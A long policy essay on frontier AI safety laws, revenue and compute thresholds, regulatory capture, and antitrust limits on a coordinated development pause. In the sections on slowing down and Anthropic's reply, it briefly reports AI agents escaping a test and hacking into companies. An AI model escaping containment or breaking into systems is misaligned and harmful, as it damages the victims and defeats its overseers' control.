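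### The EU's threshold and its exceptions

The EU presumes that an AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, whatever the developer's revenue. A start-up with no customers could therefore have the same safety duties as Google. It can argue under Article 52 of the AI Act that its model exceptionally poses no such risk, but the European Commission decides.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the criteria it may consider include the model's size, its benchmark results and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the numerical tests miss. This discretion makes the EU's rules better at catching a dangerous model from a small firm, but makes a newcomer's duties harder to predict.

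A recital to the Act says that compliance should take account of a developer's size and that small firms, including start-ups, should have simplified ways to comply, but it does not exempt them from the safety duties.

Article 53 gives open models a clearer exemption. A developer that releases a model under a free and open licence, and publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use, is exempt from the article's documentation duties but must still meet those on copyright and training data. An open-weight start-up loses this exemption if its model poses a systemic risk, and it then also takes on heavier duties.

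### Duties below the revenue limit

In California and New York, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue still has some duties if it trains a model above 10^26 operations. Gluck notes that it must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Its report needs only basic facts about the model, nearly all of which most developers would publish anyway.

Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California forbids them to retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers, and requires them to tell those staff about their rights. New York exempts universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models.

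The state laws give officials little power to enforce these duties against smaller firms. The $1 million penalty in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies only to large frontier developers, as does the main penalty in New York's law. A start-up that failed to report an incident would break the law but not face those penalties. Its employees in California could still sue over retaliation, and other laws might apply to a false statement.

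The FRONTIER Act would be riskier for the smallest firms. It would exempt them from the framework, registration and audit requirements, but its penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day applies to every frontier developer. A start-up that reported an incident ten days late could owe up to $10 million.

### When growth reduces profit

A size limit creates a threshold notch if a firm's duties jump when it crosses the limit. Suppose a developer must spend $5 million a year on compliance once its revenue passes $500 million, and its profit before that expense is 20% of revenue. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

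| Annual revenue | Profit before compliance | Compliance cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 510 | 102 | 5 | 97 |
| 525 | 105 | 5 | 100 |
| 600 | 120 | 5 | 115 |

The developer makes less profit with revenue between $500 million and $525 million than if it had stopped at $500 million. The width of this range is the compliance cost divided by the profit margin on additional sales, here $5 million divided by 0.2. If the developer kept 60% of each extra dollar, the range would be only about $8 million wide.

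A firm that multiplies its revenue within a year would rarely have reason to stay below the $500 million threshold. A developer growing from $400 million to $800 million would have to turn away $300 million in sales to remain exempt. At a 20% margin, it would give up $60 million in profit to save $5 million in compliance costs. Even if its revenue were going to reach only $510 million, holding back would probably delay the duties by just a year. Investors would also object, because if they valued the company at ten times its revenue, giving up $10 million in sales would reduce its value by $100 million.

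A firm near the limit could try cheaper ways to stay under it than turning away customers. State law uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer might delay some December sales until January. Delaying sales would be less useful under the FRONTIER Act, which uses a 36-month period that moves forward every month. Splitting the company in two would not help under any of these texts, because they all count the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control.

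Under the affiliate rule, an acquisition can also change a developer's status immediately. If a company with $2 billion in revenue bought a start-up that had trained a frontier model, the start-up would become part of a large frontier developer. A minority investment would not have this effect unless it gave the investor control. The extra duties might make a takeover slightly less attractive to a buyer with no AI business, but they would add little for a buyer that already complies.

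### Evidence from France's 50-employee rule

Research on French labour law shows that firms respond to size limits. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). Many labour laws applied only to firms with at least 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. The researchers found unusually many firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop in the number of firms at the limit.

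They then used an economic model to estimate the cost of the rules. For a firm above the limit, the cost was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. The estimated loss to the whole economy was 3.4% of GDP if wages could adjust only partly, and 0.9% if they could fall freely. The clustering is visible in the data, but the estimated losses depend heavily on assumptions about wages.

The clustering of French manufacturers just below 50 workers may not recur at the $500 million revenue limit. A manufacturer can choose to stay at 49 workers for years, but a successful AI developer has less control over its revenue and much more to lose by holding it down. There are also very few frontier developers, so even a strong response to the limit would involve only a handful of firms.

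The French result is probably a better guide to compute thresholds, because a developer chooses how much computation to use. Training a model with 5% less computation would usually make it only slightly less capable, so a developer loses little by stopping just below a limit. The incentive to do so is probably strongest at the EU's 10^25 threshold, where even a developer with no revenue takes on the full safety duties. In California and New York, a developer with little revenue gains much less by staying below 10^26, because the duties it avoids are light.

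### Does risk depend on the developer's revenue?

In *More on SB 53* (2025), Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, argues that the revenue exemption contradicts the purpose of S.B. 53. He writes that a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". By his reasoning, a law meant to reduce the danger from powerful models should apply to whoever trains them.

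Chilson also argues that size limits give competitors different costs for the same activity, can discourage challengers from growing, and can favour large companies that leave the regulated work to exempt suppliers. He adds that because the limit counts all revenue, it could apply to any of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million, including banks and hospital systems, if they trained a frontier model. He concedes that nearly all of them will license a model instead, which keeps them outside the law.

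Chilson is right that revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. But a legislature can have more than one aim, and the same duty takes a larger share of a small firm's budget. Chilson thinks S.B. 53's costs outweigh its benefits for companies of every size, but acknowledges that an exemption could keep the law from protecting incumbents and could encourage newcomers to attempt very large training runs. The exemption also goes beyond the California Legislature's stated aim of not burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", because the revenue limit exempts small companies at the frontier from most duties too.

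Defenders of the exemption can reply that firms able to train such models rarely stay small. Supporters of S.B. 1047 made the related argument in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a $100 million cost threshold would leave the vast majority of AI start-ups with few or no new duties. A firm that can raise that much for one training run has investors who expect large sales, and it would soon lose the exemption if it achieved them.

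The reply is persuasive about the long run but less so about a firm's first year. Suppose a new developer releases its first frontier model in March 2028 and earns $3 billion from it by December. State law classifies developers by the previous year's revenue, so the developer would have none of a large developer's duties until January 2029. Its first model, built by a team with little experience of managing severe risks, would reach the market under the lighter rules. A laboratory that used its model only for its own research could remain exempt from a large developer's duties for much longer.

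xAI is a useful test of the reply. Its own revenue in the year before it released Grok 3 was probably well below $500 million. Had S.B. 53 been in force, xAI would probably still have counted as large, but only because Elon Musk also controlled the social network X, whose revenue was far above the limit. An independent start-up with the same model would have been exempt from most duties.

Chilson expects legislators to narrow or remove the exemption once they have the political will, and advises firms to plan for this. If investors agree, they will expect start-ups to face the full compliance costs sooner, so the exemption will encourage less entry than its terms suggest.

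### Cheaper training and open-weight models

The revenue exemption is easiest to defend while dangerous models are expensive to train. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, shows how little a capable model can cost. DeepSeek reported that the final training run cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. The model used 37 billion of its parameters at each step and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

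6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The model's training compute was about a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the EU's, so only a decision by the Commission could have brought the model under the EU's systemic-risk rules.

Epoch AI projects that a fixed compute threshold will cover more models each year. But better training methods let developers reach a given level of capability with less computation, so a model could match the dangerous abilities of today's frontier models and still fall below the threshold.

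Revenue is an especially poor measure of the influence of open-weight models, because a developer can give away a model that millions of people use and earn very little from it. The developer also cannot withdraw the weights if someone later discovers a dangerous ability. But open-weight developers are among the most important entrants behind the frontier, and heavy obligations could stop them from releasing models that other start-ups rely on.

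New York's original bill addressed knowledge distillation, a cheap way to make a capable model by training it on the output of a larger frontier model. A distilled model counted as a frontier model if the computing cost of training it was over $5 million. But the bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a start-up that made one distilled model for $6 million would still have been exempt. The amended law has no distillation clause.

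Lowering the compute threshold would cover more of these models, but it would also burden many developers whose models are harmless. The two-step approach that Bommasani and colleagues favour looks better. A modest compute threshold would identify models worth testing, and developers would face heavier duties only if their models had dangerous capabilities. If a public body ran the tests, a small developer would not have to pay to find out whether those duties applied to it. It would be difficult, though, to find tests that both developers and regulators trust.

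The FRONTIER Act would make it hard to adapt in this way, because the official in charge could raise its thresholds but not lower them. California left the decision with its legislature, which acknowledged in S.B. 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the definitions cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

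## How large developers can use safety rules to keep rivals out

Legislators can remove the exemptions that protect small developers, and large developers have more money and staff to influence legislators. Critics of AI regulation often claim that the leading developers want safety rules because the rules would hurt their competitors more. Two economic theories explain how this could work and suggest when it would fail.

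### Two theories of rules that suit incumbents

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and benefits most from it. An industry can want four things from the state: subsidies, limits on new entrants, control over substitute and complementary products, and fixed prices. A rule that shuts out rivals may be worth millions to each established firm but cost each voter only a few dollars, so the firms have a good reason to organise while voters have little reason even to find out about the rule.

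Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. States tended to allow heavier trucks where many farmers owned trucks, and where railways mostly carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete. A state could defend a weight limit as protection for its roads, but the limit also depended on who would gain or lose from it.

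Stigler also observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government rationed oil imports, it gave the smallest refiners the largest quotas relative to their size. The start-up exemptions in S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act fit this part of his theory better than they fit the idea that the largest firms always win.

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why a firm might support a rule that costs it money. Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals. If a rule raises the rivals' costs, they supply less at any given price, which leaves more demand for the dominant firm and lets it charge more. The dominant firm gains if, at its original output,

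rise in the price it can charge > rise in its own average cost.

Suppose a leading developer has 10 million subscribers, and a rule requires developers to check every answer their models give. Complying costs the leader $2 per subscriber a year and its smaller rivals $10. If the rivals raise their prices and the leader can then charge $5 more a year without losing subscribers, it gains $3 on each, or $30 million a year. If it can charge only $1 more, it loses $10 million a year.

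A fixed cost helps the leader only if it makes a rival leave the market or stay out of it. Suppose the rule instead costs each developer $30 million a year, and a small rival closes because of it. The remaining leaders gain 300,000 of its customers, each worth $150 a year in profit. The figures below are in millions of dollars a year.

| Situation | Profit each leader gains | Cost to each leader | Net effect |
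|---|---|---|---|
| One leader | 45 | 30 | +15 |
| Four equal leaders | 11.25 | 30 | −18.75 |
| Small rival is exempt and stays open | 0 | 30 | −30 |

With four leaders, each pays the full cost of the rule but gets only a quarter of the customers, so none of them would want the rule as a way to keep rivals out. If small firms are exempt, the leaders gain nothing. S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act are poor tools for this strategy because several large developers bear the costs and most small ones don't. A ban on open-weight models would be a much better tool because it would cost nothing to a developer that never releases its weights.

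### How a voluntary code can exclude newcomers

A voluntary code can have the same effect as a law if established firms write it to suit their own products. Suppose these firms all sell access to models on their own servers and agree that a safe developer monitors its users continuously. A developer of open-weight models could not comply, because other people run its models on their own computers. The code would not bind that developer, but customers might conclude that its models were unsafe.

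Established developers already work together in other ways that affect companies trying to catch up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese competitors that train on their models' output, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The three companies say this copying breaks their terms of service, but stopping it would also remove one of the cheapest ways to catch up. Ten days after that report, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he wanted American AI to succeed without companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

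A code also stops being voluntary in practice if a government treats it as a condition of release. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that this happened to the federal testing programme within weeks of the June executive order. The administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise calls the review "voluntary" in name only. But both developers were market leaders, so these cases are better evidence of the government's power over releases than of harm to newcomers.

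### The letter about the White House framework

A secret voluntary code can also hinder newcomers, because they can't prepare for rules they haven't seen. The White House finished its framework for reviewing unreleased frontier models by 1 August 2026 but did not publish it. According to The Next Web, an official said the government was not going to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

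The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor reported that they and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August. Both reports could be right if the draft left out the details. The administration generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from these conversations, according to Gold (2026) in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

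On 9 September, 28 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left. They sent copies to three senior officials and to the leaders of both parties in Congress.

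The signatories accepted that the government might have good reasons, such as national security, to withhold parts of the framework. But they argued that the government had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, because officials who see a model first can also deny or restrict the public's access to it. They added that Congress needed to see the framework while drafting its own rules.

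They argued that secrecy puts smaller and open-source labs at a competitive disadvantage. Sharing the framework only with the largest companies, they wrote, "may unduly influence market structure, enable regulatory capture, and entrench" the use of those companies' models.

The letter gives no example of a developer that lost business this way, and the signatories were advocacy and policy groups, not AI companies. But a developer that knows the tests can run them early and plan its release around the review, while one that doesn't must decide whether to submit a model without knowing what would count as a failure. Semafor called this a potentially "complicated choice".

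The damage may be small if, as Dahlkamp and colleagues reported, the framework exempts open and lower-cost models. But a start-up would struggle to rely on an exemption in a document it hasn't read. Publishing at least the thresholds would solve most of this problem without revealing any sensitive tests.

The non-profit Protect Democracy had already sued to obtain the framework under freedom of information law. Democrats were still pressing the White House about it on 6 October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). A week later, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear who had access to it and which models it covered.

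### When a safety agreement among competitors is lawful

Antitrust law limits what competitors can do through a voluntary code. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds of agreement whatever the justification, including most agreements to limit output.

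Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) explains how the risk grows as developers commit themselves more firmly. The table combines this analysis with a 2014 statement on cybersecurity by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposes that statement as a model for AI.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
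|---|---|
| A developer decides by itself to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Competitors share technical information about threats, but not prices or business plans | Low, if regulators treat AI as they treated cybersecurity |
| Each developer hires the same auditor, which can trigger a pause | Moderate, because one firm's failed test limits another's output |
| Competitors formally agree to pause together | High, because a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output |

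A pause works better if developers make firm commitments, check on each other and punish anyone who cheats. Felstead points out that these same features would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

A good motive may not make the agreement legal either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because courts applying the Sherman Act must presume that competition is good, and can't excuse firms from it even if they argue that it is dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

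The Supreme Court dealt with the abuse of a safety standard in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988). A private association published an electrical safety code that many state and local governments adopted as law. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit for electrical wiring, asked the association to approve it. Without breaking the association's rules, makers of steel conduit recruited 230 new members to attend the annual meeting and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390.

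The steel makers argued that they were in effect lobbying governments, which antitrust law protects. The Court disagreed, because the association was a private body whose members included competitors with a financial interest in the result. A firm that helps decide such a standard can be liable for the harm the standard itself causes in the market. The Court added that competitors may set standards together only on the understanding that they will act in a "nonpartisan manner". If frontier developers wrote a code to exclude open-weight models for commercial reasons, and customers then avoided them, the developers of those models could rely on this case.

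Antitrust law gives newcomers some protection against a private code that excludes them, but hardly any against a statute that does the same, for two reasons. First, competitors can lobby for a statute together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railways had not violated the Sherman Act by campaigning for laws that would hurt truckers, even if that was their aim. Second, as Felstead notes, a developer that stops work because a statute requires it is obeying the law, not conspiring with its rivals.

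Congress could also give an industry body legal powers. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes turning the Frontier Model Forum into a version of FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal supervision. Every large developer would have to join and would get a board seat. The government would approve the rules, and the statute would shield the members' cooperation from antitrust claims.

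Thomas doubts that the members could do much to keep rivals out, since compliance would add little to the cost of a frontier model, as Belfield argued about compute thresholds. Potential entrants could also object to proposed rules during public consultations. The cost argument is weaker for cheaper models, so the membership threshold would matter a great deal, and the firms with seats on the board would have an interest in where it was set.

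### The dispute over slowing down together

These legal questions became practical in the autumn of 2026. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked into at least two companies. That month, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the workers had asked Washington to help build a plan for slowing down.

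On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow down together. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman added that the companies did not need to wait for a waiver before starting work.

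Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

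The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Executives who publicly endorse the same idea have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and their appeals to the government are probably protected. A private timetable for delaying new models would be much stronger evidence. The lawsuit still shows the risk Felstead described, since the companies faced a claim for damages within a week of discussing the idea.

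The request for an exemption also drew accusations of self-interest. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant the exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as broad, though Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow exemption. President Trump made nearly the opposite criticism, asking why the companies wanted regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

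Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports that critics fear a slowdown would consolidate the leading developers' power just as others were trying to catch up. That would depend on the slowdown's terms. A follower six months behind the leaders would catch up if only the leaders stopped for six months. If everyone stopped, the gap would remain and the leaders would go on selling the best models. If developers instead agreed not to exceed a certain level of capability, the follower could catch up to that level while the leaders waited.

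Anthropic has said it would expect to pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company trying to protect its lead would set this condition, but so would one afraid of letting a less careful rival take the lead. The condition is therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. A leader's insistence on stopping developers that were still well behind would be stronger evidence.

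Most of the antitrust experts who answered a survey in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many thought official guidance would help. The Justice Department could, for example, review a proposal and say whether it planned to challenge it. One expert warned of a long history of "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse but also proposes a way to structure safety talks. Developers can meanwhile act alone, as Anthropic did when it paused some training in early September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

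### Who supported and opposed the safety bills

Large developers mostly did not support the bills that placed the heaviest burdens on small firms, which suggests that they did not want safety laws mainly to exclude rivals.

| Bill | Support | Opposition or criticism |
|---|---|---|
| S.B. 1047 (2024) | Elon Musk, who ran xAI; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and the trade group Chamber of Progress |
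| S.B. 53 (2025) | Anthropic | Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association; OpenAI asked for other ways to comply |
| RAISE Act (2025) | OpenAI and Anthropic, when the governor signed it | Andreessen Horowitz; Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark criticised an early version |

S.B. 1047 is the best test of whether large developers support safety rules that could keep rivals out, because it had no revenue exemption. OpenAI argued in a letter to the bill's sponsor that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but said it was not certain of this. If the bill would have protected the market leaders, most of them either did not see that benefit or valued their own freedom more.

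Clark's criticism of the RAISE Act also conflicts with the simple claim that large developers support safety rules to keep rivals out, since he warned that the bill could hurt smaller companies. One of its sponsors replied that he had designed it not to apply to them. In California, legislators added a $500 million revenue threshold to S.B. 53 while industry groups were lobbying against the bill. Incumbents trying to burden start-ups would have resisted that change.

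According to the theory of raising rivals' costs, a firm can gain from a rule that is cheap for it to follow but expensive for other large firms. Anthropic already had a detailed safety framework, so S.B. 53 probably cost it less than it cost some competitors. This could explain why Anthropic supported the bill, but so could a sincere belief that it was good policy. Neither the theory nor a good safety record explains Musk's support for S.B. 1047, since xAI had not yet published a framework.

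The FRONTIER Act would place its strictest duties on the largest developers. Altman has said that OpenAI welcomes a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements", but that statement does not endorse the bill. On 16 September, the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked senators to have the government, "not AI companies", write binding rules and to let states go further. The Act would not fully meet these demands because it would displace many state rules.

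Much of the money in this dispute has gone into elections. In August 2025, backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a new political committee opposing what they saw as excessive AI regulation. It campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta funded separate committees for state elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

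Andreessen Horowitz presents itself as a defender of start-ups, and its opposition may be a sign that investors feared the costs to new firms. But it has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, so it has a stake in large developers as well as start-ups.

### Supporting a mild rule to avoid a strict one

A company may support a weak standard because it expects a stricter one otherwise. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this strategy in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to spend time and money campaigning for a law. If firms have already cut enough, campaigning is no longer worthwhile.

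Suppose a strict law would bring consumers benefits worth $100 million, and campaigning for it would cost them $30 million. If firms do nothing, consumers will campaign. But if firms voluntarily provide $75 million of those benefits, the law would add only $25 million, so consumers won't campaign. The firms then avoid having to meet the law's remaining requirements, which are often the most expensive.

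Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found that toxic emissions fell more in American states with higher conservation group membership, which suggests that firms responded to the threat of regulation. In their model, consumers aren't worse off when firms respond this way, because they could still have campaigned for regulation. The strategy is therefore compatible with a real improvement in safety.

The record on AI laws partly fits this model. OpenAI opposed S.B. 1047, then asked California to accept the EU code as compliance with S.B. 53, and later supported the weakened RAISE Act. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 came soon after calls for binding rules and independent audits. But developers may have preferred better-drafted rules. A law is also a less certain way to prevent regulation than a voluntary promise, since legislators can amend it later. Anthropic does not fit the model well.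 In June 2026 it proposed mandatory testing and giving the government legal power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the proposal as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

### The critics' case and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's proposals have made it the main target of accusations of regulatory capture. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares them to an approval process designed by innovative drug companies and so costly that generic drugs could never reach the market. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. These critics don't have to show that Amodei is insincere, because a company can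 believe in a rule that also protects its revenue, and may then examine the arguments against it less carefully.

Amodei replies that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies (Fortune (2026)). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that AI is advancing far faster than political institutions usually act. Mandatory tests would also affect Anthropic early, because the leading developers are usually the first to build models with dangerous abilities. The break-ins of 2026, some of them by Anthropic's own models, show that the danger is more than a sales pitch.

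The reply is convincing for laws like S.B. 53, which exempt most small firms, but less so for open-weight models, where Anthropic's commercial interest is clearest. Miller (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*, reported that in July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 20 technology companies in urging policymakers not to restrict such models broadly. OpenAI and Google signed Nvidia's open letter a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic says it opposes a ban, but Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that the restrictions it wants would remove what makes the models useful. The signatories have interests too. Nvidia, for instance, sells chips to the many firms that run open models.

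A mandatory safety test could favor closed developers, depending on how it treats safeguards. A closed developer can filter dangerous requests and cut off users who misuse its model, but an open-weight developer can't, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards. If open-weight models were therefore tested without safeguards and closed models with them, the test would block open-weight releases at a level of capability that closed developers could still sell. There is a good safety reason for this difference, but it would also protect closed developers from their cheapest competitors in part of the market.

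## How legal rules can make entry easier

Safety laws can also remove obstacles for newcomers. They can make an unknown firm easier to trust, clarify what regulators expect of it, stop careless rivals from undercutting it, and replace several sets of rules with one. Each benefit depends on how legislators design the law. The American state laws provide less of these benefits than one might expect, largely because they exempt small developers from most duties.

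### Making an unknown firm credible

A hospital choosing an AI supplier cannot easily tell whether a model is safe. It may trust Google because of its record, but a start-up has none. Suppose the hospital would pay $100,000 a year for a safe model and $20,000 for an unsafe one, and believes half of all unknown suppliers are safe. It will then pay an unknown supplier at most $60,000. A careful start-up that needs $70,000 to cover its costs cannot make the sale, although its model is worth $100,000 to the hospital. Once careful start-ups give up, the hospital has reason to expect the remaining unknown suppliers to be unsafe, and it will offer only $20,000.

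In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), the economist Hayne Leland showed that quality tends to fall in this way whenever sellers know more than buyers. In his model, buyers know only the average quality on the market, so every seller gets the same price. The best sellers have better opportunities elsewhere and leave first. A minimum standard excludes the worst sellers, which raises the average quality and the price and brings some of the better sellers back. Buyers who would have been content with a cheap, mediocre product lose out. Leland found that a minimum standard is most likely to help when quality is cheap to provide and buyers care a lot about it, have little use for a poor product and will not buy much less if the price rises. Customers such as hospitals probably care a lot about the quality of frontier AI, but providing it is probably not cheap for a small developer that has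 to pay for its own tests.

Leland also found that an industry that sets its own standard is likely to make it too strict, because the remaining firms can charge more when fewer can sell. Most promises in the voluntary AI codes are weak, but this does not contradict his finding, which concerns standards that shut out any firm that fails to meet them. Voluntary codes do not shut firms out. His warning applies better to proposals that would give an industry body legal powers, or to a government that copies the industry's rules into law.

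Later work qualifies the case for a legal minimum. Metzger, in a working paper for the FTC, agreed that the problem is general but found that a minimum standard may or may not be worthwhile. Using different assumptions about suppliers' other opportunities, he found that quality is not always too low. Gehrig and Jost (1995), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, showed that suppliers may choose to enforce a standard themselves, especially if they are few and monitoring is cheap. There are few frontier AI developers, but monitoring their safety practices is expensive.

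Certification might serve newcomers better than a compulsory minimum standard. According to Healthcare Economist's blog summary of his paper, Leland thought certification would probably be better than licensing even where licensing helps. A careful start-up could pay for a certificate to reassure hospitals, while another could sell an uncertified model to customers who do not need certification.

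The state laws do little to make start-ups credible. A developer with revenue of $500 million or less does not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor, so a customer learns very little from its compliance. It could hire an auditor anyway, but that would be voluntary certification. The EU's code is more useful because a start-up whose model falls under the systemic-risk rules can sign it whatever its revenue, and the European Commission then monitors whether the start-up keeps its promises.

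### Telling firms what regulators expect

The best evidence that clear rules help later entrants comes from medical devices. American companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a high-risk device such as a heart valve. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern compared the first device in each new product category with those that followed. The first devices spent 34% longer, or 7.2 months, in the approval process, which implies about 28 months for first devices and 21 for later ones. Stern roughly estimates that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

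Stern attributes the delay mainly to uncertainty about what evidence a company should submit and how officials should judge it. How new the technology was had little to do with it. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the example of implantable defibrillators, which the FDA first approved in 1983. Modified versions that the agency put in a new category from 1998 still took longer to approve, despite its years of experience with similar devices.

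Published guidance reduced that uncertainty. An early version of Stern's study (2014), which used approvals from 1977 to 2007, found that later entrants' approval times fell by about 40% once the FDA had set out what an application should contain and how it would be evaluated. The reduction averaged 6.1 months across nine devices with such guidance, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. FDAnews lists savings ranging from 2.8 months for heart valves to 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents.

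Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports that small private companies, those with revenue under $500 million, made 14% of follow-on devices but 7% of truly new ones. This fits Stern's explanation that firms with little money cannot afford the delay pioneers face, though small firms may have other reasons to avoid untested products.

Stern compared a clear approval process with an unclear one, but did not test whether newcomers would do better with no approval process. Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* comes closer to answering that question by studying device types that the FDA deregulated. After deregulation, entry increased, innovation rose most among smaller and less experienced firms, and severe adverse events did not become more common. Guidance can therefore make a demanding rule easier to comply with, but newcomers may still prefer a lighter one.

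AI laws do not yet make clear what counts as safe enough, which is where clarity would matter most. Their compute thresholds and reporting deadlines are already precise. No state makes a developer wait for approval, so guidance could not shorten a wait as it did at the FDA. The state laws mostly let developers decide what is safe enough. For the largest developers, the proposed FRONTIER Act would have independent verifiers decide, but nobody has settled how they should weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk.

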